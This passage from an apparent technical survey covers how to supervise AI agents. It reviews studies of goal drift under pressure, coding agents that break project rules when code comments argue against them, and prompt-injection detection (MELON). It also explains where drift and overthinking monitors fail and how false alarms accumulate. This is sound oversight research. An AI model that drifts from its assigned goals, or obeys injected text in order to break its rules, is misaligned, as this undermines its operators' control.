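The last column is the most useful because it lets a program test each item after every edit. The layer can find out what a step does by comparing the files before and after it. This reveals a conflict only once the step has happened, so it makes sense to try risky steps in a copy of the project first.

The list of objectives has to be updated when the user changes a request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents whose users revise a request over several messages. The agents did worse than when they received the final request without the revisions, and the number of messages didn't account for most of the drop. They often correctly left out goals the user had deleted. On tasks that involved calling functions, a common error was to put a new value into the wrong argument. Searching old messages for the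 latest value doesn't prevent this, so each item on the list needs a fixed identifier and a record of what depends on it.

The list of objectives should include more than the current request. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Siu et al. (2026) build a persistent profile of an agent's purpose from its role and the intentions of the organisation and the developer. Their detector can then flag an action that serves the user's request but exceeds the agent's purpose, such as a bank's support agent writing a customer's school essay.

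A person or program still has to extract the items from text. If a model mislabels a preference as a constraint, the layer will enforce it at every step, so the user should see the list before a long run starts.

### Experiments on goal drift

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each stock served one of these goals at the expense of the other. The agents then received emails and news articles that supported the competing goal but never told them to switch. The main drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

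When the prompt stated the profit goal without emphasis, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, and all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent that takes over another agent's work may therefore need closer supervision than one that starts fresh.

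Some models recovered only halfway. In a version where the goal changed after 32 steps, most of the models that took over invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks that the fund already held. A monitor that read only the latest action would conclude that the agent was back on course. Menon and colleagues scored the whole portfolio instead:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

S and M are the amounts invested in stocks that serve the goal and the other goal, respectively, and T is the total budget. If 70 of a budget of 100 is in stocks that serve the goal and 30 is in stocks that serve the other goal, drift is 0.3, even if the latest purchase was correct. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to check the state of the project as well as the newest edit.

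The results come from simple environments with two clearly opposed goals. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered better from inherited drift. Neither simulation is a good basis for predicting how often an agent will drift in ordinary use.

### Experiments on disagreeing instructions

Menon and colleagues also tested agents with two directly conflicting instructions. The system prompt set the profit goal, and a user message immediately afterwards asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B ranked third on this test, although it drifted readily in others. Builders therefore need to test an agent for both kinds of conflict.

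A list that records sources would reveal this disagreement before the first trade. The supervisor must then determine which instruction the agent is following, and tool calls are better evidence of that than the agent's explanations. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a controlled study of instruction conflicts, gives the model five tools in one type of scenario and counts the first one it calls as its choice.

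Siu et al. describe another check, MELON, which can catch instructions hidden in a web page or document. It runs the agent with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something else in its context is probably causing them.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests in a row. A file in the project contained a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. One rule put speed first by telling the agent to reuse the stored result of a login check instead of repeating the check. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it broke it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule favoured security, the agents mostly followed it.

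An alarm about GPT-5 mini would correctly report that the agent broke the rule, but the agent may have had a good reason. In a related test, one comment was presented as a mandatory notice prompted by outside auditors. An agent that obeyed it may have taken it for a newer instruction from someone with authority. In that case, the agent broke the rule because its sources disagreed, but this looks like goal drift if the monitor counts only violations. The alarm should therefore include the text that the agent read just before it broke the rule.

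Saebo and colleagues found that searching the code for fixed text patterns was more reliable than asking a language model to judge it. One search checked whether the code set `anonymize` to true or false. This works because the researchers chose rules whose violations are visible in the code, which isn't true of many real constraints. The language-model judge looked only for deliberate violations. In some runs without hostile comments, it disagreed with the pattern search, which suggests that those agents broke the rule without deciding to. A builder could use the search to find violations and the judge to help explain them.

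### AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent for drift while it retries a failed task. The system observes the first attempt without intervening. If that attempt fails, a language model diagnoses the cause, and the agent tries again with guidance based on the diagnosis.

The monitor is there because agents stop following the guidance. In 173 retries without the monitor, 99% of agents were following the guidance immediately after receiving it, 71% at step 5 and less than half soon after step 13. A run is counted as not following the guidance from its first violation onwards, even if the agent later resumes following it, so these figures may understate how many agents were following the guidance at any one moment.

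AgentTether detects drift by comparing the agent's current action with the active intent, which is made up of the original task and the guidance. It converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and scores how dissimilar they are. It then compares the score with a threshold of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. A language model has to confirm high-risk cases.

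After tool calls, AgentTether uses a moving average so that a single exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. With the weight of 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues chose, the usual formula is

mₜ = 0.3dₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

where dₜ is the new score and mₜ is the average. Suppose the average is 0.30 and the agent takes two ordinary actions that each score 0.80. The average rises to 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.50, and then to 0.555, which is above it. For a destructive action, 0.45 would already be too high. But this check happens after the tool has run, so it can't replace a fixed check in front of irreversible commands.

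Three other checks look for repeated calls, missing or unexpected actions, and forgotten guidance. AgentTether intervenes only when it has explicit evidence, and it waits for a cooldown period between interventions. It begins reminding the agent of forgotten guidance only after five steps and five tool calls, and gives at most three of these reminders per run. It stops intervening once the agent has completed all the expected corrections.

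Zhao and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of the 261 tasks on its first attempt. The table shows how many of those it completed within three retries.

| Method | Tasks repaired | Share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 | 43.1% |
| Guidance only | 74 | 60.2% |
| Guidance and monitor | 85 | 69.1% |

The monitor repaired a net 11 more tasks than guidance alone, ten of them in banking. In banking, it repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone did not, and failed on 3 that guidance alone had repaired (p = 0.021). On airline tasks, it gained two repairs and lost two. With GPT-5.4, it added 4 repairs among 86 failed banking tasks.

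AgentTether intervened an average of 11.3 times per task in the 13 banking tasks it rescued and 29.3 times per task in the three it lost. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings about a necessary action can make the agent replan instead of carrying it out. The limit of three applies only to reminders, and a cap on all interventions in a run might have helped.

These results provide little evidence about the drift score itself. Most interventions in the rescued tasks were reminders about guidance, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the system without the drift detector. The monitor also ran only after a known failure, so nobody knows how often it would disrupt an agent that was about to succeed on its first attempt.

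Few studies test conflict monitors directly. The fund and coding experiments measure how agents behave without a supervisor. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether models notice contradictory constraints in a user's instructions, which is easier than noticing a conflict that emerges 20 steps into a run. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tests a drift detector based on embeddings, and found that its accuracy depended more on the choice of reference texts than on the embedding model or the formula. But the detector scores the user's prompts, so a 60-step run that follows a single request would get only one score.

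### When the test requires a new interface

Suppose the only way to make the invoice test pass, without hard-coding 41.30 or breaking other tests, is to add the extra argument to `total()`. The agent then can't both pass the test (G1) and follow the interface rule (C1), although this conflict isn't apparent from the user's request.

A detector that compares each new plan item with each constraint on the list would be the first to flag a problem. Because the plan is prose, this comparison probably needs a language model, but for the item added at step 23, the model only has to recognize that a `rounding` argument would change the arguments of a public function. The exact check for C1 would raise an alarm only after the edit, which the agent still hasn't made at step 26.

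AgentTether's drift score would probably miss the conflict. The user's request is about a failing test, the function `total()` and the public interface, and the plan item is about an argument of the same function, so the two texts have similar embeddings. The word "not" in "must not change the interface" barely changes the subject, so an edit that breaks the rule may look closer to the request than the harmless step of reading `money.py`. With invented scores of 0.25 for the edit and 0.45 for reading the file, both stay below their thresholds, so AgentTether never sends the edit to the language model that confirms high-risk cases.

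Ranking the goal and the rule by source doesn't help, because both come from the same user. The agent hasn't drifted, since it is still trying to make the right test pass. From step 6 it alternated between two edits that undo each other, but both serve the same goal, so this is a loop rather than interference between goals.

The alarm at step 23 establishes only that one plan breaks the rule, and another plan might satisfy both items. The layer can look for evidence by recording which items each distinct edit satisfies, and by trying the new argument in a copy of the library:

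| Edit | Does the invoice test pass? | Does the interface stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Round each line before adding | No (41.31) | Yes |
| Round once, after adding | No (41.29) | Yes |
| Add a `rounding` argument, in a copy | Yes | No |

No edit satisfies both the test and the interface. Three failed edits are enough reason to tell the user that the two requirements may conflict, though they don't prove that a solution is impossible. The agent can't resolve the conflict with its 26,000 tokens of reasoning at steps 24 to 26, because the choice between the test and the interface is the user's to make.

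## Judging whether the agent is reasoning too much or too little

The invoicing agent reasoned too much at steps 24 to 26 but too little during the earlier loop, where it wrote about 200 tokens per step. Examining for longer why one edit gave 41.31 and the other 41.29 might have led it to a different fix. The right amount of reasoning for a step depends on the possible benefit of thinking further and the extra tokens it would take.

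### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated thinking as something a program should do only when it is worth the price. Their game-playing program estimated the utility of each possible search step and took the most useful ones first. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe the general rule that follows. At every moment the agent must either deliberate or act, and it compares the expected values of the two. For one more piece of thinking, the value of computation is

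VOC = E[U(after thinking)] − U(now) − C

U(now) is the expected utility of acting on the current best answer, E[U(after thinking)] is the expected utility of acting after more thought, and C is the utility lost to computation and delay. The agent should keep thinking only while VOC is positive.

Thinking therefore has no value if it can't change what the agent does next. An agent that will run the test whatever it concludes should run it without thinking further. The downside of thinking also depends on the situation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning while a sandstorm approaches. More planning gives a better decision, but it uses power and leaves less time to take precautions.

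### Stopping when an answer is always available

An agent can stop reasoning early only if it already has an answer it can use. Schut and Wooldridge mention MYCIN, an early medical program. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a conclusion before then, although a physician often has to act on early signs. An anytime algorithm avoids this problem because, once it has found a first answer, it always has one available, and the answer improves with more time.

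A performance profile records how good the answer is after each amount of time. Suppose an agent's accuracy is 0.70 after one budget of reasoning, 0.80 after two, 0.84 after three and 0.85 after four, and that each extra budget costs as much as 0.03 of accuracy:

| Budgets used | Accuracy | Gain from the last budget | Extra cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | 0 | 0.70 |
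| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The agent should stop after the third budget, because the fourth improves accuracy by less than the penalty for using it. If the penalty were 0.05 per budget, the best stopping point would be the second. Judging whether an agent is overthinking therefore requires first deciding how to weigh its time against accuracy.

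A profile is an average, and a particular run can progress faster or slower. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) therefore developed a way to monitor an anytime algorithm while it runs. Their method takes account of how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the utility of an answer changes over time, how well the monitor can estimate the answer's quality, and how much monitoring reduces the net value. If each check in the example reduced the net value by 0.01 and the monitor checked after each of the first three budgets, the net value would fall from 0.78 to 0.75. When every run follows the average, a fixed limit of three budgets does better than a monitor. Checking is worthwhile only when runs differ enough that some should stop early and others should continue.

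### The trouble with looking one step ahead

In the first example, the agent could find the best stopping point by checking whether the next budget would raise accuracy by more than the added penalty for using it. Now suppose accuracy is 0.70, 0.71 and 0.85 at the three budgets. Moving to the second budget raises accuracy by 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.03, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops at the first, with a net value of 0.70. Continuing to the third would have given a net value of 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79.

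Russell and Wefald made this one-step assumption, and showed that it is "untenable in general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello, which used the assumption, soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Lin also assumes that each step of planning will be the last, but recalculates at every step, so an agent that stops planning and acts can plan again later. That doesn't help an agent whose next action is to submit its final answer.

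Algorithms often improve their solutions late in a run. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement, and that others improve again when they switch to a new kind of search. A coding agent is in such a setup phase while it reads files before its first fix.

The remedy is to look further ahead. In *Learning When to Quit*, Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021) let the planner continue if any later stopping time has a higher expected utility than stopping now. They studied robot motion planners, whose progress is uneven. In one of their examples, the planner usually finds a long way around a wall first, and path quality jumps when it later finds a short route through a narrow gap.

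The robot can't predict such a jump from the current run alone, so Sung and colleagues train a neural network on earlier runs. They run the planner for a long time on training problems, work out afterwards when it should have stopped, and train the network to decide whether to stop from the history available at each moment. Someone with enough logged agent runs could do something similar, provided the logs include runs that continued past the point where a supervisor would have stopped them.

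Griffiths and Lieder's method instead learns where to place its estimate of the value of thinking between two limits. The lower limit is the one-step estimate, and the upper limit is the value of learning everything relevant.

### Why the best policy can be out of reach

Even an agent that knows exactly how much it will gain from each hour of thinking may be unable to work out how to spend its hours. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance with three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third city. One extra hour changes the whole allocation, so a company that assigned its hours one at a time would miss the better plan.

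They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method would exist if returns always diminished, but setup phases violate that condition. They also studied a robot that can test several sites for metal before choosing where to dig. If silver is worth 3 and copper 2, then once a test finds silver, testing for copper is pointless, because a positive result would not change where the robot digs. The best next test therefore depends on the last result, and choosing the first test well is NP-hard even in very simple cases. A third problem, choosing tests to determine the state of the world, is harder still in its general form.

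Lin adds that deciding how long to think also takes time, which leads to the same regress as monitors that need monitors.

These results concern the worst cases of dividing effort among several problems or options, so they are less discouraging for a supervisory layer than they sound. Deciding only whether one agent should stop or continue is easier, and Sung and colleagues could compute the best policy for a simple version of that problem by dividing time and quality into coarse steps. Distributing a token budget over 20 subtasks is the hard problem, and a layer that does this should use a rough rule.

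### Early exits from a chain of reasoning

A language model doesn't behave like an anytime algorithm. It gives its answer at the end, and more reasoning can make the answer worse. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, cite several studies in which models left a correct solution after prolonged deliberation. Early-exit methods deal with the first problem by extracting an answer before the model has finished:

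- Budget forcing cuts the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens and prompts for an answer.
- DEER has the model write a trial answer when it is about to change direction, for example at the word "Wait", and stops if the model is confident enough in that answer.
- Dynasor-CoT asks for an answer at regular intervals and stops when several in a row agree.

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) monitors how the model is reasoning rather than what it would answer. Jev, a faster commercial decision model, reads the reasoning while the first model is still working. Given a text and a statement about it, Jev returns the probability that the statement is true, without writing an explanation.

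The reasoning model pauses after every 256 tokens, or up to 128 tokens later if it is in the middle of a line. Jev then reads the task and the most recent reasoning, at most 2,048 tokens in total. To detect overthinking, Jev judges whether the model has reached a final answer but keeps checking it without naming a specific concern. Jev doesn't see reminders the model has received, so it responds only to what the model itself writes.

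SOMA adds up these judgements as log-odds. If p is the latest probability, the running score S becomes

S ← max(0, S + log(p / (1 − p)))

A probability above 0.5 raises S and one below 0.5 lowers it, but never below zero. When S first becomes positive, SOMA inserts a reminder that the model may be repeating itself and resets S to zero. The model decides how to respond. If S then reaches a threshold h, SOMA ends the reasoning and gives the model 64 tokens for its final answer. If S falls back to zero first, the episode ends, and another rise triggers a new reminder.

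With p = 0.8 at every scan and a threshold of 1.5, each scan adds log 4, or about 1.39:

| Scan | Score after the scan | What SOMA does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Inserts the reminder and resets the score |
| 2 | 1.39 | Waits |
| 3 | 2.77 | Takes over |

If the reminder had worked and p had dropped to 0.1 at the second scan, the score would have stayed at zero and the model would have continued without interruption.

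Adding log-odds this way treats each scan as independent evidence. But consecutive scans read mostly the same text, so a misleading passage can count several times. The score is therefore not a real probability, and it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate as a sequential betting test can. Qian and colleagues instead choose the threshold by experiment. For each candidate threshold, they count the tasks that the model gets right alone but wrong with SOMA, and they pick the lowest threshold that causes the fewest of these disruptions.

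This calibration used 200 questions for each combination of model and problem. The resulting thresholds for overthinking were 0.25 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama below). At 0.25, a single scan with p above 0.56 after the reminder is enough to trigger a takeover, so behaviour can count as "persistent" after one more scan. SOMA took over in 161 of the 200 calibration runs with Qwen3-8B, which corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong. Because so few answers changed, a different sample of questions could easily have produced a different threshold.

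### What SOMA saved, and at what cost

Qian and colleagues compared SOMA with the other early-exit methods on 2,117 questions in mathematics and science:

| Method | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B tokens | R1-Llama accuracy | R1-Llama tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91.0% | – | 84.4% | – |
| Budget forcing | 90.4% | −8% | 84.6% | −5% |
| DEER | 88.1% | −54% | 78.1% | −26% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 91.4% | −6% | 85.0% | −13% |
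| SOMA | 91.3% | −36% | 84.8% | −16% |

SOMA saved 36% of the tokens on Qwen3-8B and 16% on R1-Llama, with no loss of average accuracy. No other method came close on Qwen3-8B, but Dynasor-CoT did about as well on R1-Llama.

The averages obscure some variation because 62% of the questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On AIME contest problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a gain of four questions out of 60, but each method answered each question only once, with some randomness in the output. On MATH-500, the same model answered seven fewer of the 500 problems correctly. Neither change is good evidence that stopping early makes a model more or less accurate.

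The reminders accounted for part of the token savings. In a test on the MATH-500 and AIME problems, reminders alone reduced Qwen3-8B's token use by 16%, takeovers alone by 22%, and the full system by 42%. Takeovers alone saved less than the full system because calibration without reminders required a much higher threshold.

The second problem was unanswerable questions, which leave out information or contradict themselves. Jev judges whether the model has noticed the flaw but is still trying to produce a definite answer. When Jev takes over, it makes the model say it doesn't know and explain why. The table includes a prompt that encourages models to abstain, a method that counts expressions of uncertainty, and a probe trained on each model's activations.

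| Method | Qwen3-8B: abstains when it should | Qwen3-8B: abstains when it shouldn't | R1-Llama: abstains when it should | R1-Llama: abstains when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.5% | 2.4% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Abstention prompt | 82.2% | 10.1% | 52.2% | 4.6% |
| Uncertainty count | 85.8% | 8.9% | 62.7% | 5.0% |
| Trained probe | 86.5% | 5.0% | 67.6% | 4.5% |
| SOMA | 87.2% | 8.0% | 59.4% | 4.8% |

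SOMA raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 70.5% to 87.2%. The trained probe did nearly as well with fewer false abstentions, and did better on R1-Llama, so SOMA's main advantage is that it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. In a smaller test on these questions, reminders alone raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate only from 72% to 74%, while the full system raised it to 92%.

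Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which is unusual in practice. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 3.8 points on the answerable half, from 88.7% to 84.9%, and rose by 16.7 points on the unanswerable half. If every error counts equally, the gain outweighs the loss only if at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable. A builder who expects a smaller share should calibrate on a realistic mixture.

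Two of the published cases show that the monitor can't distinguish unnecessary checking from checking that would correct an error. In one, R1-Llama simplified a trigonometric expression correctly and kept checking it. SOMA stopped it after 1,120 tokens, whereas the unsupervised run used 21,665 tokens to reach the same answer. In the other, the model made an error while reducing a fraction, reached 81/625 and had begun to check it when SOMA stopped it, leaving the wrong answer. When Qian and colleagues let the same run continue, the model found the inconsistency almost immediately and reached the right answer, 243/625.

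Jev judged the text accurately both times, since the model had an answer and was rechecking it without naming a concern. But the value of another check depends on the chance that the answer is wrong, which Jev doesn't estimate. If an outside test is available, the layer should run it before taking over. The model can then stop reasoning if the answer is correct, and has a reason to continue if it isn't.

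The savings also don't account for the resources used by monitoring. A scan runs after every 256 tokens that the model writes and can read up to 2,048 tokens. Qian and colleagues did not measure the delay or price of the calls to Jev. Scanning every 128 tokens instead raised the savings on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 48% in the smaller test, but needed 1.5 to 2 times as many calls.

### Training the controller

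Wen and colleagues trained their controller, a model with 4 billion parameters, instead of giving it a rule. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, MetaCtrl chooses whether the reasoning model should continue, be more concise, skip unnecessary steps or conclude. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the final answer. Among correct solutions to the same problem, shorter ones earn a bonus:

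e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

L is the length of the solution, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct solutions. If three correct solutions take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their bonuses are 1, 0.5 and 0 times a fixed weight. A wrong answer gets the same penalty at any length, so stopping a failing run sooner doesn't increase the controller's reward.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained with, MetaCtrl raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over seven benchmarks and cut length by 53.3%. The same controller also reduced token use on models it wasn't trained with. Qwen3-14B used 50.3% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose by 2.9 points. A 32-billion-parameter model used 45.6% fewer tokens on four benchmarks, but its accuracy didn't improve (62.1%, compared with 62.3% without the controller).

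Wen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model with 552 billion parameters, as the controller. With the same reasoning model, the small trained controller scored 7.6 points higher and used 7.3% fewer tokens. Builders therefore can't assume that prompting a strong general model to decide when another model should stop will be enough.

The reasoning models in these two studies are much smaller than frontier models, and they expose their full reasoning. Commercial models may not expose theirs, and a builder usually can't pause one mid-response. The builder can instead judge the reasoning between steps and adjust the effort setting for the next step.

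### Detecting too little reasoning

Cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy most on hard problems. In Wen and colleagues' baseline without a reasoning phase, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 87.4% on MATH-500, and from 63.3% to 23.3% on the harder AIME 2024 problems. DEER's results are consistent with this. It saved the most tokens of any method in the SOMA comparison, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on another contest, AMC 2023, fell from 95.0% to 77.5%.

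Too little reasoning is harder to detect than too much, because a monitor can see repeated checks in the text but can't see a check the model never made. SOMA's statements describe something the model is still doing, and none of MetaCtrl's four actions prompts the model to reason more than it would have anyway.

A monitor for an agent has more evidence to use, because it can check whether the agent skipped an action that should have come first. An agent that edits a function without having read the code that calls it has probably thought too little, however long its reasoning was. Editing without testing afterwards is a similar sign, and among the SWE-agent runs that Deng analysed, it was more common in the unsolved ones. A monitor needs only a list of expected checks to detect these signs, and writing that list is much easier than estimating how many tokens a problem needs.

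### Setting the effort in advance

Another option is to choose the depth of reasoning before the agent starts. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tested a router called MetaController. Before answering a question, the same model labels it fast or slow, using up to 60 tokens. Fast questions get a direct answer, and slow ones go through a structured prompt with planning, monitoring and evaluation phases.

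Routing helped a little on one task. Qwen3-8B predicted the output of short programs correctly 57.88% of the time, compared with 55.88% when every question took the slow path. But on CorrectBench, where the model has to find and correct errors, routing lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 68.14% to 57.34%. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the router judged questions by their wording, so it treated short questions that needed careful checking as easy. Once the router had chosen the fast path, the model could not switch to the slow one.

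The router seems to have made the opposite mistake on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B scored 80.71% with direct answers (the fast path) and 69.55% with the structured prompt (the slow path). With routing, it also scored exactly 69.55%, which suggests that the router sent every question down the slow path. A router has to predict which path will work better for a particular model, rather than which questions are hard.

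*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) adjusts the model's effort between attempts. The model rates a problem's difficulty d from 0 to 1 and gets 400 + 400d tokens to solve it. It then grades its own solution, and a low grade raises the difficulty rating for the next attempt. On 659 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.42% with this system and 68.44% with the better of two other self-correction methods. The system took 27–37% longer than those two methods.

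The adaptive budget probably doesn't explain the gain. The competing methods had 800 tokens for every solution, the most that Oh's system ever allows. Oh's system also chooses from 20 problem-solving strategies, which the other methods don't have. The difficulty rating is also self-reported, so it has the same weakness as the stated confidence that Theron tested. A builder can learn from the design that an early guess about difficulty should be open to correction, preferably by a test result instead of the agent's grade of its own work.

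### When to plan again

Replanning is also a computation, so the same rule applies to it. Lin compares two expected costs of reaching the goal:

VOC = Q(act) − Q(think)

Q(act) is the expected cost if the agent follows its current plan now, and Q(think) is the expected cost if it spends the next moment improving the plan. The agent should replan when Q(think) is lower than Q(act). Suppose the current plan should take 20 more steps, and a better plan would take 12. If replanning takes three steps and has a 50% chance of finding the better plan, the expected total is 3 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 19 steps, so the agent should replan. If the chance is only 25%, the expected total is 21, and the agent should keep its current plan.

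This also explains why plan churn is wasteful, since an agent that has learned nothing since its last plan probably won't make a better one by trying again.

A deadline affects how much an agent should plan, because a plan is useless if the agent can't finish it in time. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that must divide its planning time among several possible plans without knowing how long each will take to work out or carry out. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a simple approximation performed almost as well as a much slower search. If an agent has a step limit, a supervisor can at least rule out any plan that needs more steps than remain.

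The invoicing agent has 34 steps left at step 26, so time isn't yet the problem. SOMA's overthinking monitor would probably miss the wasted reasoning at steps 24 to 26, since the agent has no final answer to recheck. The monitor for unanswerable questions fits better, if the agent acknowledges in its reasoning that the test and the interface rule may conflict. With p = 0.8 at each scan and the threshold of 4 that Qian and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B, this monitor would insert a reminder at the first scan and take over at the fourth, after 1,000 to 1,500 tokens.

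The earlier loop needs a different rule. Each step contained only about 200 tokens of reasoning, so a monitor that restarted its count at every step would never reach its first scan. Even if it counted across steps, it would be checking for too much reasoning when the agent was doing too little. By step 13 the agent had made four edits, and each had failed its test with one of the same two results. That is a good reason to raise the effort setting for step 14, before the agent writes another version of the same edit.

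## Deciding when an alarm should lead to an intervention

In the invoicing run, detectors raise alarms from step 3 onwards, and the first is false. A supervisory layer that acted on every alarm would interrupt the agent while it was still reading its files, but waiting for certainty would let the agent loop until step 21. The layer therefore needs a rule for which alarms to act on and how long to wait before acting.

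### Small error rates add up

Suppose a monitor checks every step and raises a false alarm on 1% of the steps in healthy runs. If the alarms are independent, a healthy run of 40 steps escapes them all with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The monitor therefore raises at least one alarm in 33% of these runs. For a false-alarm rate f and a run of n steps, the share is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| False alarms per step | 40 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
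|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 1% | 33% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If each of the 200 runs in the earlier batch lasted 40 steps, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt about 53 of the 160 healthy runs. Even if it caught all 40 failing runs, only 43% of the runs it interrupted would have needed help. To interrupt no more than 5% of healthy 40-step runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per step.

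Real alarms are rarely independent. An agent that polls a slow build may set off the same detector ten times in one run. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step could therefore affect anywhere from 1% of runs, if the alarms all fall in the same few runs, to 40%, if no two alarms share a run. A builder should count the healthy runs that contain at least one alarm, because the rate per step doesn't determine that number.

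Clustering also makes it less useful to require two alarms in a row before intervening. If each step of a healthy run had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, fewer than 0.4% of 40-step runs would contain two in a row. But during polling, a second alarm almost always follows the first and adds no new evidence.

### Bold and cautious agents

Stopping an agent to review its plan takes time even when the alarm is right. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes before they disappear. The agent chooses a hole, plans a route and sets off, while holes continue to appear and disappear.

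The experiments varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how often the agent reconsidered. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reviewing plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, provided planning was quick, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to their plan but reconsidered after a relevant event, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. These agents did better than agents that ignored such events.

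When a coding agent works in its own copy of a project, the files change only when the agent edits them, so a supervisor has little reason to force reviews on a fixed schedule. An agent that books flights needs more frequent reviews because prices and availability change. In both cases, events such as a failed test or a cancelled flight are better triggers for a review than a fixed schedule.

The analogy is limited, because plans in Tileworld went bad because the world changed, whereas a language-model agent's plan can be wrong from the start. A bold agent with such a plan would carry it out to the end even if the world never changed.

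### How often agents fix their own errors

An intervention is also unnecessary if the agent was about to correct the error itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often this happens. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 trajectories from agents that use desktop programs and websites. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The labels record where each error began, where the agent visibly noticed it, and where the agent corrected it without help.

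In one trajectory, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to continue. A monitor that intervened at step 4 would have been right about the error but saved only a few steps.

Across the dataset, the agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them by themselves. The last column below shows the number of remaining errors per trajectory.

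| Tasks and model | Trajectories | Errors | Self-recovered | Unresolved errors per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Desktop, Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| Desktop, all three | 986 | 1,202 | 54.8% | 0.55 |
| Web, GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

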